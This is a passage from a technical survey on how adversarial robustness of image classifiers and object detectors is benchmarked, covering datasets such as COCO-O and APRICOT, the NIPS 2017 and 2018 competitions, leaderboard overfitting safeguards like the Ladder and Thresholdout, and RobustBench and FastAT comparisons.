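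Mao and colleagues asked whether progress on COCO was just overfitting to its test set. They found that longer training raised the COCO score without making detectors more robust for their level of accuracy, and they suggest that overfitting may be the reason. Their data can't show whether it is, because it includes images such as sketches and tattoos, which differ in kind from COCO photos. A new test set that replicates COCO's, as ImageNetV2 does for ImageNet, would be better evidence.

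They also tested three methods meant to make detectors more robust, using effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues applied to classifiers. For detectors, it is the mAP on COCO-O minus 0.45 times the mAP on COCO, where 0.45 is the slope of the trend among 11 classic detectors. RobustDet lowered its base detector's score from 42.0% to 31.0% on COCO and from 18.7% to 13.7% on COCO-O. Effective robustness hardly changed (from −0.18 to −0.28), so the drop on COCO-O mostly reflects the drop on COCO. Training on images with altered artistic styles raised the COCO-O score of Faster R-CNN from 16.4% to 20.4% and lowered its COCO score by only 0.7 points.

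Michaelis and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that this style training helps with synthetic corruptions. Their COCO-C dataset applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and JPEG compression, to COCO's test images. According to Mao and colleagues, COCO-C lowers a standard detector's score by 49.8%, compared with 55.7% for COCO-O. The gain from style training on artificial corruptions also appeared on real pictures. But anyone can generate the 15 corruptions, so researchers can tune a defence to COCO-C as easily as to ImageNet-C.

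### Corrected labels

COCO's labels contain errors. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) inspected thousands of its masks, the hand-drawn outlines that trace each object's shape. Many were coarse, ignored holes such as those in scissor handles, or treated a bunch of bananas as one object. In 410 cases, two masks covered nearly the same area, often with different labels for the same object.

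Researchers made COCO-ReM by redrawing COCO's masks with a segmentation model, adding missing objects from other sources and checking the whole validation set by hand. That set now has 40,689 labelled objects, up from 36,781. All fifty detectors tested scored higher on COCO-ReM than on COCO, by up to 7.7 points, and many pairs swapped ranks. Detectors that draw sharp outlines gained the most. Since a model drew the new outlines, some of this advantage could come from resembling that model's style, although the manual checks make a large bias less likely.

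These scores are for masks, whereas most work on defences scores boxes. The gains also came almost entirely from strict IoU thresholds, and the two sets of labels gave similar results at 0.5, so the errors probably won't change AP50 comparisons much. Missing labels could still distort the results somewhat, because a detector that finds an unlabelled banana gets the same penalty as one that, under attack, detects a banana that isn't there. COCO's training split also contains near copies of validation images (3%), but these should matter even less when all the detectors train on that split.

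For comparing defences, then, the lack of a common strong attack is a bigger weakness than COCO's pictures or labels.

### The GARD programme

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to improve this kind of testing with a four-year programme called GARD. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA criticised much of the earlier work on images for using datasets too simple to evaluate large-scale defences. GARD's tests would use data on the scale of ImageNet or larger.

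The call also separated the people who build defences from those who test them. Defence teams would propose their own data for early development, a government evaluator would design the test scenarios, and another group would build the testbed. No organisation could work on both the defences and the testbed. Every phase would include at least one test in the physical world, and teams would get ample notice of the scenarios.

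Two numbers would measure success. Let $N$ be the accuracy without an attack, $P$ the accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ the accuracy under attack with the new one. The measures are

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence recovers, and DIBD compares the defence's gain with that of the existing defence. The targets for images in the three phases were ambitious, at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 for DFOM and 1.3, 2 and 3 for DIBD. With accuracy measured by AP50, the robust Faster R-CNN with the ResNet-50 backbone has a DFOM of $(25.5-0.1)/(62.2-0.1) \approx 0.41$ on COCO, although this is for small pixel changes, not GARD's scenarios.

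The plan was weaker on attacks, because GARD would rely only on published ones. The testbed group could adapt these to a scenario, but inventing new attacks was outside GARD's scope, and testing a new defence may require an attack that nobody has written yet.

DARPA (2021) released the programme's tools to the public. The tools include Armory, a software testbed that runs defences against known attacks in set scenarios, and a collection of deliberately flawed defences for researchers to practise on. The programme manager, Bruce Draper, compared this openness to cryptography, where systems improve because anyone may try to break them.

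### Photographs of real patches

The release also included APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) made 60 patches to attack three detectors trained on COCO. Each patch is meant to make a detector report one of ten COCO classes, such as "apple" or "person". Twenty volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones. The development set has 138 photos of six patches, and the test set has 873 photos of the other 54. A defence tuned on the development set is therefore tested on new patches, photographed by different people in different places.

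The researchers also pasted the patches into COCO images to compare digital tests with real ones. The table shows how often each patch fooled the detector it was made for.

| Detector | Intended class, pasted | Intended class, photographed | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

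Size explains part of the difference. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones typically covered about 2%. Among patches for Faster R-CNN that covered less than 10%, the photographed ones produced the intended class more often than the pasted ones (15% compared with 7%), but still caused false objects of any kind less often (41% compared with 80%).

Testing with pasted patches can also give a misleading picture of how well a defence works. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches under varied conditions. On these photographs, PAD did worse than many defences it had beaten on pasted patches, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

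Braunegg and colleagues trained a network to find patches by pasting them onto COCO's training images. It reached an AP50 of 94.3% on the APRICOT test photos. A second network, trained on squares and circles of random noise, reached 93.6%. Both had probably learned to spot brightly coloured, highly textured shapes, so they might miss a patch that blends into its surroundings. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which introduced SAC, later added an exact outline of each patch to APRICOT's labels.

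### Simulated scenes with a separate test set

APRICOT's patches are already in the photographs, so researchers can't adapt them to a new defence. Armory's *Scenarios* describes two later datasets that solve this problem by putting a green screen in each scene. The software fills the screen with a new patch and matches the lighting, so researchers can design an attack for each defence. One dataset uses real photographs and the other uses street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. On the real photographs, one attack produced the intended object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression as a defence.

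The CARLA data has separate development and test sets. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports mAP for simple baseline defences on street scenes under two patch attacks, Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch. Some scenes have only colour images, and others also have depth measurements.

| Input and attack | Development, no defence | Development, defended | Test, no defence | Test, defended |
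|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Robust DPatch | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Colour and depth, Robust DPatch | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Colour and depth, Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The defence for colour images was JPEG compression, which made results slightly worse on the development set and even worse on the test set. There is no result for JPEG compression against the stronger Adversarial Patch attack, which lowered the undefended detector's score from 0.79 to 0.38 on the test set. The defence for colour and depth images improved results by 7 and 10 points on the development set and by 8 and 7 points on the test set, so its gains held.

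This is only weak evidence that gains on development data carry over to test data. The development set has 31 images and the test set has 20. A second CARLA dataset, which shows scenes from above, has no test results for defended models. The defended models were also baselines for other teams to beat, so their designers had little reason to tune them closely to the development scenes. Under the Adversarial Patch attack, the undefended detector with depth scored 16 points lower on the test scenes than on the development scenes, a larger difference than the defence made on either set.

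## Do secret or newly collected images make comparison fairer?

Nobody can tune a defence to test images that they have never seen. Since 2017, the organisers of several contests have therefore collected new photographs and kept them secret until the entries were final. But a defence that does well on secret images can still fail later, as the winner of the largest early contest did within about a year.

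### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran the contest for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. To make overfitting less likely, Kurakin and colleagues collected pictures that fit ImageNet's classes but had never appeared in a public dataset. They labelled each picture with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Participants received 1,000 pictures for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

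This way of labelling probably favours easy pictures, because a classifier has already recognised them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that one of the baseline defences classified 97.9% of the clean competition images correctly. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested reached 82.9% on the official validation set. Competition scores are therefore not comparable with scores on ImageNet.

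Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on every picture and then every defence on the results. For each batch of 100 pictures, the attacks had to stay within a limit drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The attacks had no access to the defences and could not query them, so they relied on transfer, which means that an image made to fool one model often fools others too.

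For a defence $d$, a set of attacks $A$ and $N$ images $I_k$ with correct labels $y_k$, the score was

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big],$$

the average accuracy over all attacks. After the contest, the organisers also worked out each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most.

| Rank | Team | Average over attacks | Worst attack |
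|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks. The organisers left out attacks that crashed or ran out of time, and the raw scores imply that 145 counted. A defence could therefore fail on every picture under one attack and lose only 0.7 points. Many attacks were also weak. Sixty-five of the 156 aimed for a particular wrong class, and the best of these succeeded only 40% of the time.

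Ranking the defences by their accuracy under the worst attack would have put the defence in 24th place first. Even that accuracy overstates robustness, because different attacks may cause a defence to misclassify different images.

### Why the winning defence failed

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won with a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches a classifier. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) explains that ordinary denoisers remove much of the noise but do badly because the classifier's layers amplify whatever is left. In one test, an ordinary denoiser raised accuracy under attack only from 14.5% to 20.0%.

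The team therefore trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's internal response instead of the pixels. With $x$ for the clean image, $\hat x$ for the denoised one and $f_l$ for the output of a late layer of the classifier, the loss is

$$L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

In the same test, this raised accuracy to 75.2%, close to the defended model's 76.2% on clean images. The competition entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

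Liao and colleagues described their defence as robust to both white-box and black-box attacks (in a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model). But they made their "white-box" images by attacking the classifier alone, then passed them through the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that such attacks should be called "oblivious", because the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

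In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and classifier together as a single network. The denoiser had usable gradients, so they could use the standard iterative attack from adversarial training without modification. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the smallest in the competition, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. It could also make the model give any wrong answer they chose, with 100% success.

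One argument for the original test comes from Liao and colleagues, who argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so robustness to black-box attacks is more useful. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They wrote that even a black-box attacker knows which defence is in use and lacks only its exact parameters.

The defence also did poorly against later black-box attacks. CAAD 2018, a contest with nearly the same rules, doubled the largest allowed change to 32/255. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) won its attack tracks. For the untargeted track, they used a network trained to turn clean pictures into adversarial ones, and simply doubled the size of its changes. On the 1,000 development images from 2017, it fooled the winning denoiser every time and the runner-up 99.9% of the time. The larger limit explains part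 of this, but they had also trained the attack on eight classifiers, two of which were part of the denoising defence.

The secret images showed that the denoiser's high score did not come merely from fitting the test images. The team had trained it on altered versions of ImageNet training pictures, and it worked on photographs the team had never seen. But testing on new photographs could not show how the denoiser would perform against an attacker who knew about it. Athalye and Carlini tested this with public ImageNet pictures, using the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released.

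### Letting attackers query the defence

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, argued that the 2017 contest's format had made defence too easy, because an attack that can't query a model has to be generic. In their contest the next year, an attack could submit up to 1,000 altered versions of each picture to a model and receive the predicted class, but not the model's gradients or confidence.

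The score was the size of the change needed to fool the model. For each image, the organisers took the smallest successful change found by any of the five best attacks, $A_5$. The model's score was the median over the test images $S$,

$$\operatorname{median}_{s \in S}\ \min_{a \in A_5} \|s - \hat s_a\|_2,$$

where $\hat s_a$ is the image that attack $a$ produced for that model. Taking the minimum means that a defence can't make up for one bad failure with easy wins against weak attacks, as it could in 2017.

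The plan was to update the five best attacks at regular intervals and score every model again. Each round would use 200 new secret images, and the final would use 500 that no earlier round had used. A defence that did well in July could drop down the ranking by October if somebody found a better attack. The rules also required models to always give the same answer for the same image and to treat each image separately, so that they couldn't store a clean image and use it to recognise the altered version.

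TRADES, the form of adversarial training that Rice and colleagues later retested, won the defence track. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), fooling the winning model took image changes 11.4% larger on average than fooling the runner-up. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, TRADES also resisted attacks far better than the denoiser had on ImageNet. Those tests used a different model from the contest entry, so they are stronger evidence for the method than for the entry.

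*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes an attack that came second in another track, reports that most winning models used variants of adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". The format may partly explain this, but Athalye and Carlini had already broken the 2017 denoiser, so entrants had another reason to avoid that approach.

### Servers that keep the labels

Organisers can also publish the test images and hide only the labels. ImageNet's organisers did this, using a test server that allowed two submissions a week.

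A team from the Chinese search company Baidu broke this rule. According to the organisers' statement (ImageNet, 2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rule allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these over five days in March. The organisers declared the results not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that the company's own review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

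The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* gives Baidu's error rate as 4.58% and its nearest rival's as 4.8%, a lead of only 0.22 points. On 100,000 test images, an error rate of this size has a standard error of about 0.07 points. Picking the best of 200 equally good models would lower the measured error by about 0.18 points if their mistakes were independent. Variants of one network share most of their mistakes, so the gain from picking was probably smaller than Baidu's lead. But ImageNet's organisers pointed out that a team with extra submissions can also use the test data to decide which methods to develop further, and that advantage is harder to calculate.

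A label server is not enough for testing defences under attack. Each defence needs its own attacked images, which participants would have to produce themselves, and a team could easily choose a weak attack. The 2017 organisers therefore collected programs and ran them on 100 cloud machines.

### The Ladder

Limiting submissions slows down overfitting to hidden labels. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to reveal less with each submission instead. In terms of accuracy, it works as follows:

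1. Choose a margin $\eta$, such as one percentage point.
2. Compute the new submission's score on the hidden labels.
3. If it beats the best displayed score by more than $\eta$, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
4. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

The first submission always gets a score. A run with a margin of one point might look like this:

| Submission | True score on the hidden labels | Score it has to exceed | Displayed score |
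|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | none | 52% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 53% | 52% |
| 3 | 51.1% | 53% | 52% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 54% | 53% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 54% | 56% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 57% | 56% |

The participant never learns that submission 2 was better than submission 3, which is the information the coin-flip vote described earlier depends on. Suppose there are 10,000 images in two classes and the first random sheet scores close to 50%. Only about one sheet in 44 will exceed 51%. After one does, a later sheet must exceed 52% to count, and only about one in 30,000 will. After 1,000 sheets, the participant has typically learned something useful about one or two of them instead of about 500.

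The formal guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. For 10,000 images and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees an error of at most about 16 points, at 95% confidence and with the best choice of margin. This limit grows slowly, though, reaching only about 19 points for a million submissions. In their simulated contest, the Ladder's error under a version of the coin-flip attack was no larger than chance alone would produce.

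They also give a version that calculates the margin from the data as $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the image-by-image differences between the new submission and the best one so far, and $n$ is the number of test images. If two defences differ on 10% of images, the margin is about 0.3 points with 10,000 images and 1.4 points with 500. A small secret test set would therefore hide many of the gains that papers on defences report.

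Hiding such gains may matter little. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to the submissions from the Kaggle photo-quality contest, the ranking hardly changed. They also compared the leading submission with the next nine and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found that only two differed significantly from it.

The Ladder doesn't solve the problem of multiple accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test images needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Baidu's 30 accounts would require 30 times as many images. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version, which runs a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of for each team, so extra accounts don't help.

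### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues developed Thresholdout for researchers who want answers to many questions, not just a place on a leaderboard. The researcher has full access to one dataset, while the program guards a second one, the holdout. For each question, such as "how accurate is this model?", the program does the following:

1. Compute the answer on the open data and on the holdout.
2. Compare the two. If they differ by less than a threshold (about one point, say, plus some random noise), return the answer from the open data.
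3. If they differ by more, return the holdout's answer with a little noise added, draw new noise for the threshold and reduce a fixed budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose a model scores 62.0% on the open data and 61.6% on the holdout. The program will usually return 62.0%, so the researcher learns only that the two scores are close. If another model scores 66.0% and 61.8%, the program returns something like 61.9% and uses up one unit of the budget.

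The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for answering questions about a dataset without revealing much about any single record. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the researcher can then safely use every answer to decide what to try next. The researcher can ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

This guarantee also requires a lot of data. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and a permitted error of five points at 95% confidence, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem requires about 69 million holdout images. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula's constants come from a cautious proof, but the guarantee would not apply to a secret set of 5,000 images.

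If the open data were the training set, nearly every question would use up some of the budget, because adversarially trained models often overfit strongly. The theorem also allows the first estimate to come from other data, so an organiser could use a public validation set instead. Thresholdout would then use up budget only when a defence did noticeably better on the public images than on the hidden ones.

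Both mechanisms protect against repeated selection on one test set, though such selection has had little effect on CIFAR-10 results. They would be most useful for small secret sets, where chance affects results more, but they don't make a weak attack stronger.

### Images made for the purpose

Collecting and labelling photographs is slow, so some researchers generate test images instead. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". They combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, and labelled each image with the object named in its prompt.

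The vision-language model CLIP classified about 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% on ImageNet. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that four existing models all got wrong. People then checked the remaining images. They included 679 paid workers, who agreed on 91% of the images. The final set has 4,835 images.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
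| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

The low scores come mainly from the filter, since the unfiltered images were easier for CLIP than real photographs. The filter may also affect the ranking, because models with similar designs tend to make similar mistakes. Three of the four filtering models were versions of CLIP and the fourth was a ResNet-50, so models with similar designs to these are at a disadvantage. MiniGPT-4's score is not comparable with the others because the model only had to choose between the correct class and one wrong class.

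The 2017 competition probably had the opposite bias, because its labels came from a classifier that had recognised the pictures. In both cases an existing model had helped to choose the new images, which was not true of CIFAR-10.1.

ImageNet-D is public, so designers can now tune their defences to it. Its method could still help with secret tests, since an organiser could generate a new set for every round from unpublished prompts. However, designers have the same generators and could train on millions of similar pictures.

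Some evaluations already renew their data regularly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US programme on the related problem of detecting trojans, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants in a model. Research teams submitted detection software, and the standards agency NIST tested it on data that the teams couldn't see. Each round had its own leaderboard and its own training, test and holdout data. NIST also released benchmark datasets publicly. The DARPA programme GARD separated development data from test data too, but neither programme measured the robust accuracy of ordinary image classifiers.

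### What secrecy costs

Secret test sets tend to be small, which makes scores less precise. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 images, 2.2 with 500 and 3.5 with 200. The 2018 challenge planned to save time by dropping half of the entries after testing them on ten images, and half of the rest after twenty. A good defence could easily be eliminated early by bad luck. Public test sets are larger, but researchers who attack only part of one lose much of this advantage.

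Mistakes in secret labels are also harder to find. Because anyone can look at ImageNet's validation images, Kisel and colleagues could show that many of them contain objects from several classes. During the 2017 contest, only the organisers could check the 5,000 final images. If an image showed both a dog and a ball, and the classifier had called it a dog, a person checking that label would probably have accepted it. A defence that answered "ball" would then have lost the point.

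Contests also limit how hard anyone can attack. The 2017 rules allowed five seconds per picture, and the winning untargeted attack took only ten steps. CAAD 2018 allowed even less time, so Sharma and colleagues had to cut the same attack to seven steps. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had seemed robust because earlier attacks on it were too short. Final entries for the 2017 contest were due three months after it began, whereas researchers can keep attacking a published defence for years.

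Secrecy doesn't last. Sharma and colleagues tuned their 2018 entries on the 2017 development images, and Brendel and colleagues planned to release their test images after the contest. Organisers who want to repeat a secret test have to collect and label new images each time. They also have to rerun every older defence, because scores on different sets of images are not directly comparable.

The 2017 contest kept both the test images and the defences secret. Hiding the images from the designers of defences made the comparison fairer, but hiding the defences from attackers made weak ones look strong. An organiser could keep the images secret and make the defences public. Teams would hand in their finished defences, the organiser would publish the code and trained models, and attackers would have several months to design an attack for each one. The organiser would then run the attacks on new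 images. This would cost more than either contest did, but Athalye and Carlini's attack could have counted against the denoiser before anyone declared a winner.

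## How can defences be compared fairly on public data?

RobustBench leaves the test images public and relies on rules about which models may enter and how to attack them. Croce and colleagues designed these rules after earlier public comparisons had problems. One of those comparisons, RobustML, ran no attacks itself and depended on outside researchers to submit results, which they did too rarely to keep it up to date.

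### The rules of RobustBench

Each leaderboard has a fixed dataset and threat model. The main ones apply the usual limits on how much an attack can change each pixel value, and CIFAR-100 uses the same limit as CIFAR-10. Another leaderboard uses an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and others rank models on common corruptions.

A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the organisers test themselves with AutoAttack. If a team reports its own AutoAttack result without sharing the model, the entry can appear temporarily, marked "unverified". Running every model through the same code also makes mistakes easier to correct. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues found that they had been resizing and cropping the ImageNet-C images unnecessarily. When they fixed this for all the models, the top two swapped places.

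The rules exclude three kinds of model, because AutoAttack could easily overstate their robustness:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round the pixel values. Attacks without gradients still work on these but are usually weaker. Researchers can often work around the rounding, but the workaround differs from model to model.
- Randomised models, which may classify the same picture differently on each run. This makes gradients noisy, and it also means that the usual definition of robust accuracy doesn't quite apply.
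- Models that run an optimisation for every image they classify. Computing gradients through the optimisation is difficult or very expensive, so an attacker usually has to design a special loss by hand.

A doubtful model can still meet all three conditions, so AutoAttack also prints a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the Xiao model, which had 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced that to 7.4%, and the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this type of defence reduced it further. The warning therefore gives researchers a reason to look for a better attack, but it doesn't correct the score.

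The leaderboard has a column for the best known attack and another that marks defences trained on extra data, but the second can miss synthetic images. In the 2021 version, Croce and colleagues put a cross in this column, meaning no extra data, for a defence trained on additional synthetic images. They mentioned the images only in a note under the title.

### Do the exclusions keep out good defences?

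A new defence may well use randomness or extra computation for each image, and RobustBench's rules would then exclude it however well it worked. Croce and colleagues concede that this can bias the leaderboard. They valued reliable scores over openness to every kind of defence, but plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded models appear.

The objection is strongest for randomised defences with a mathematical proof of robustness. RobustBench acknowledges that such defences can bring real improvements, but its rules require models to be deterministic.

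For defences without a proof, past results support the exclusions, since most of the randomised and optimising defences that researchers retested were weaker than reported. The computation needed for testing is a further problem. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that clean up images by compressing them, points out that diffusion models typically need about ten times as much computation as other image compressors, which makes it much harder to run a strong attack on a defence that uses one.

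RobustBench describes adaptive attacks as impossible to standardise by definition, since each is made for one defence. A designer whose model breaks the leaderboard's rules therefore has to test it with an adaptive attack and publish enough for others to try their own attacks. Being left off the leaderboard is not evidence that a defence is weak.

According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises AutoAttack for changing images so much that the results are easy to detect, and for being sensitive to image resolution. Attackers can adapt to detectors, as Carlini and Wagner did, so easy detection matters less than it otherwise would.

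### The leading entries

The table shows the top entries of two leaderboards, in the version Croce and colleagues published with their code. It labels defences by first author and year.

| Dataset | Defence | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Amini, 2024 (MeanSparse) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
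| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson, 2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Peng, 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ImageNet | Xu, 2024 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | Liu, 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet | Amini, 2024 (MeanSparse) | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |

The defences on RobustBench may no longer be the best. As of August 2025, its code had last been changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks public software. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on RobustBench's four leaderboards for small perturbations, none newer than 2024.

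MeanSparse shows why the leaderboard needs more than an AutoAttack score. It modifies a trained network by setting feature values that are close to the feature's average to that average. The team's GitHub submission (mrteymoorian, 2024) reported AutoAttack results that would have set records on all four leaderboards. The next table compares these results with the published list and with the unmodified network of the same design.

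| Leaderboard | Unmodified network | MeanSparse, as submitted | MeanSparse, as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse seemed to add between 1.6 and 2.6 points, but in the published list it does slightly worse than the unmodified network every time. The list includes no explanation for the change. The most likely reason is a stronger attack, because Bunzel's figures come from the leaderboard's AutoAttack column and still include 75.28% for the CIFAR-10 model. If so, MeanSparse would rank first when sorted by AutoAttack, but behind the network it was meant to improve when sorted by the best known attack.

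### Holding the network and the training fixed

RobustBench compares finished models, which differ in size and training data as well as training method, so a researcher can't tell from the leaderboard alone which method is best. Gowal and colleagues' method for training on generated images has three entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all using 100 million images. Robust accuracy is 58.5% with a small network, 63.4% with a larger one and 66.1% with the largest. Changing only the network therefore raises robust accuracy by up to 7.6 points, more than most new training methods add.

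Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove such differences. It covers fast adversarial training, which tries to match ordinary adversarial training at a lower cost, usually by making each training attack in one step instead of many. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in a single program with these rules:

- Every method uses the same network on a given dataset. For CIFAR-10 this is ResNet-18.
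- Every method trains for 100 passes through the data, with the same learning-rate schedule and the same image augmentation.
- No method may use extra data, whether real or generated.
- The program sets aside some training images (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and keeps the checkpoint that does best on them under a ten-step attack, so the test images play no part in the choice.
- Each result is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

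The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 s |
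| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.4% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 2,121 s |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |

The six best methods score within one point of each other, but weight averaging appears to add 6.2 points to ordinary adversarial training. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses it as the final model.

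However, Pan and Yao say they apply weight averaging to every method, so that it can't favour any of them, yet they list ordinary adversarial training with and without it and don't explain why. The simplest explanation is that the 44.33% version, without averaging, is an exception. If so, the fair baseline for the fast methods is 50.49%, and NuAT trails ordinary adversarial training by 0.4 points instead of beating it by 5.8, although it still takes less than half as long to train. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao's conclusion that one-step methods can "match or surpass" ordinary adversarial training depends on using the lower baseline.

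The other rules still make the benchmark useful. Repeating each run revealed that ELLE is unstable. Its average and standard deviation are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%, so a paper based on a single lucky run could have reported a respectable score. SSAT's accuracy was 51.5% under a 50-step version of the basic attack but only 38.3% under AutoAttack, which shows the value of testing with a strong attack.

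Identical settings can be unfair, because the learning rate that works best for one method may suit another badly. NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 but had the lowest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100, at 14.4%, and different settings might have prevented this. Each team could instead tune its own method, with the same number of attempts and the same validation images.

### The accuracy that defences give up

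A defence can also look better than it is when a paper leaves out the undefended model. Bunzel compared the ordinary accuracy of the 186 RobustBench models with that of undefended ones. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. Its column for the same network design covers only the 90 models with an exact match.

| Leaderboard | Ordinary accuracy of defences | Gap to best undefended model | Same gap, ten most robust defences | Gap to same network design |
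|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −5.9 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit | 91.8% | −7.7 | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −21.2 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −13.1 | −8.5 |

Comparing a defended model with an undefended model of the same network design gives a better estimate of how much the defence itself lowers the score than comparing it with the best undefended models, which also have better designs. The estimate is still imprecise because Bunzel took the undefended scores from model collections and papers with their own training recipes. Some defences also trained on extra images that the undefended models did not have, which would make the drop look smaller.

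Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker manipulates a share $q$ of the pictures, a model with ordinary accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$ will classify about

$$(1-q)A + qR$$

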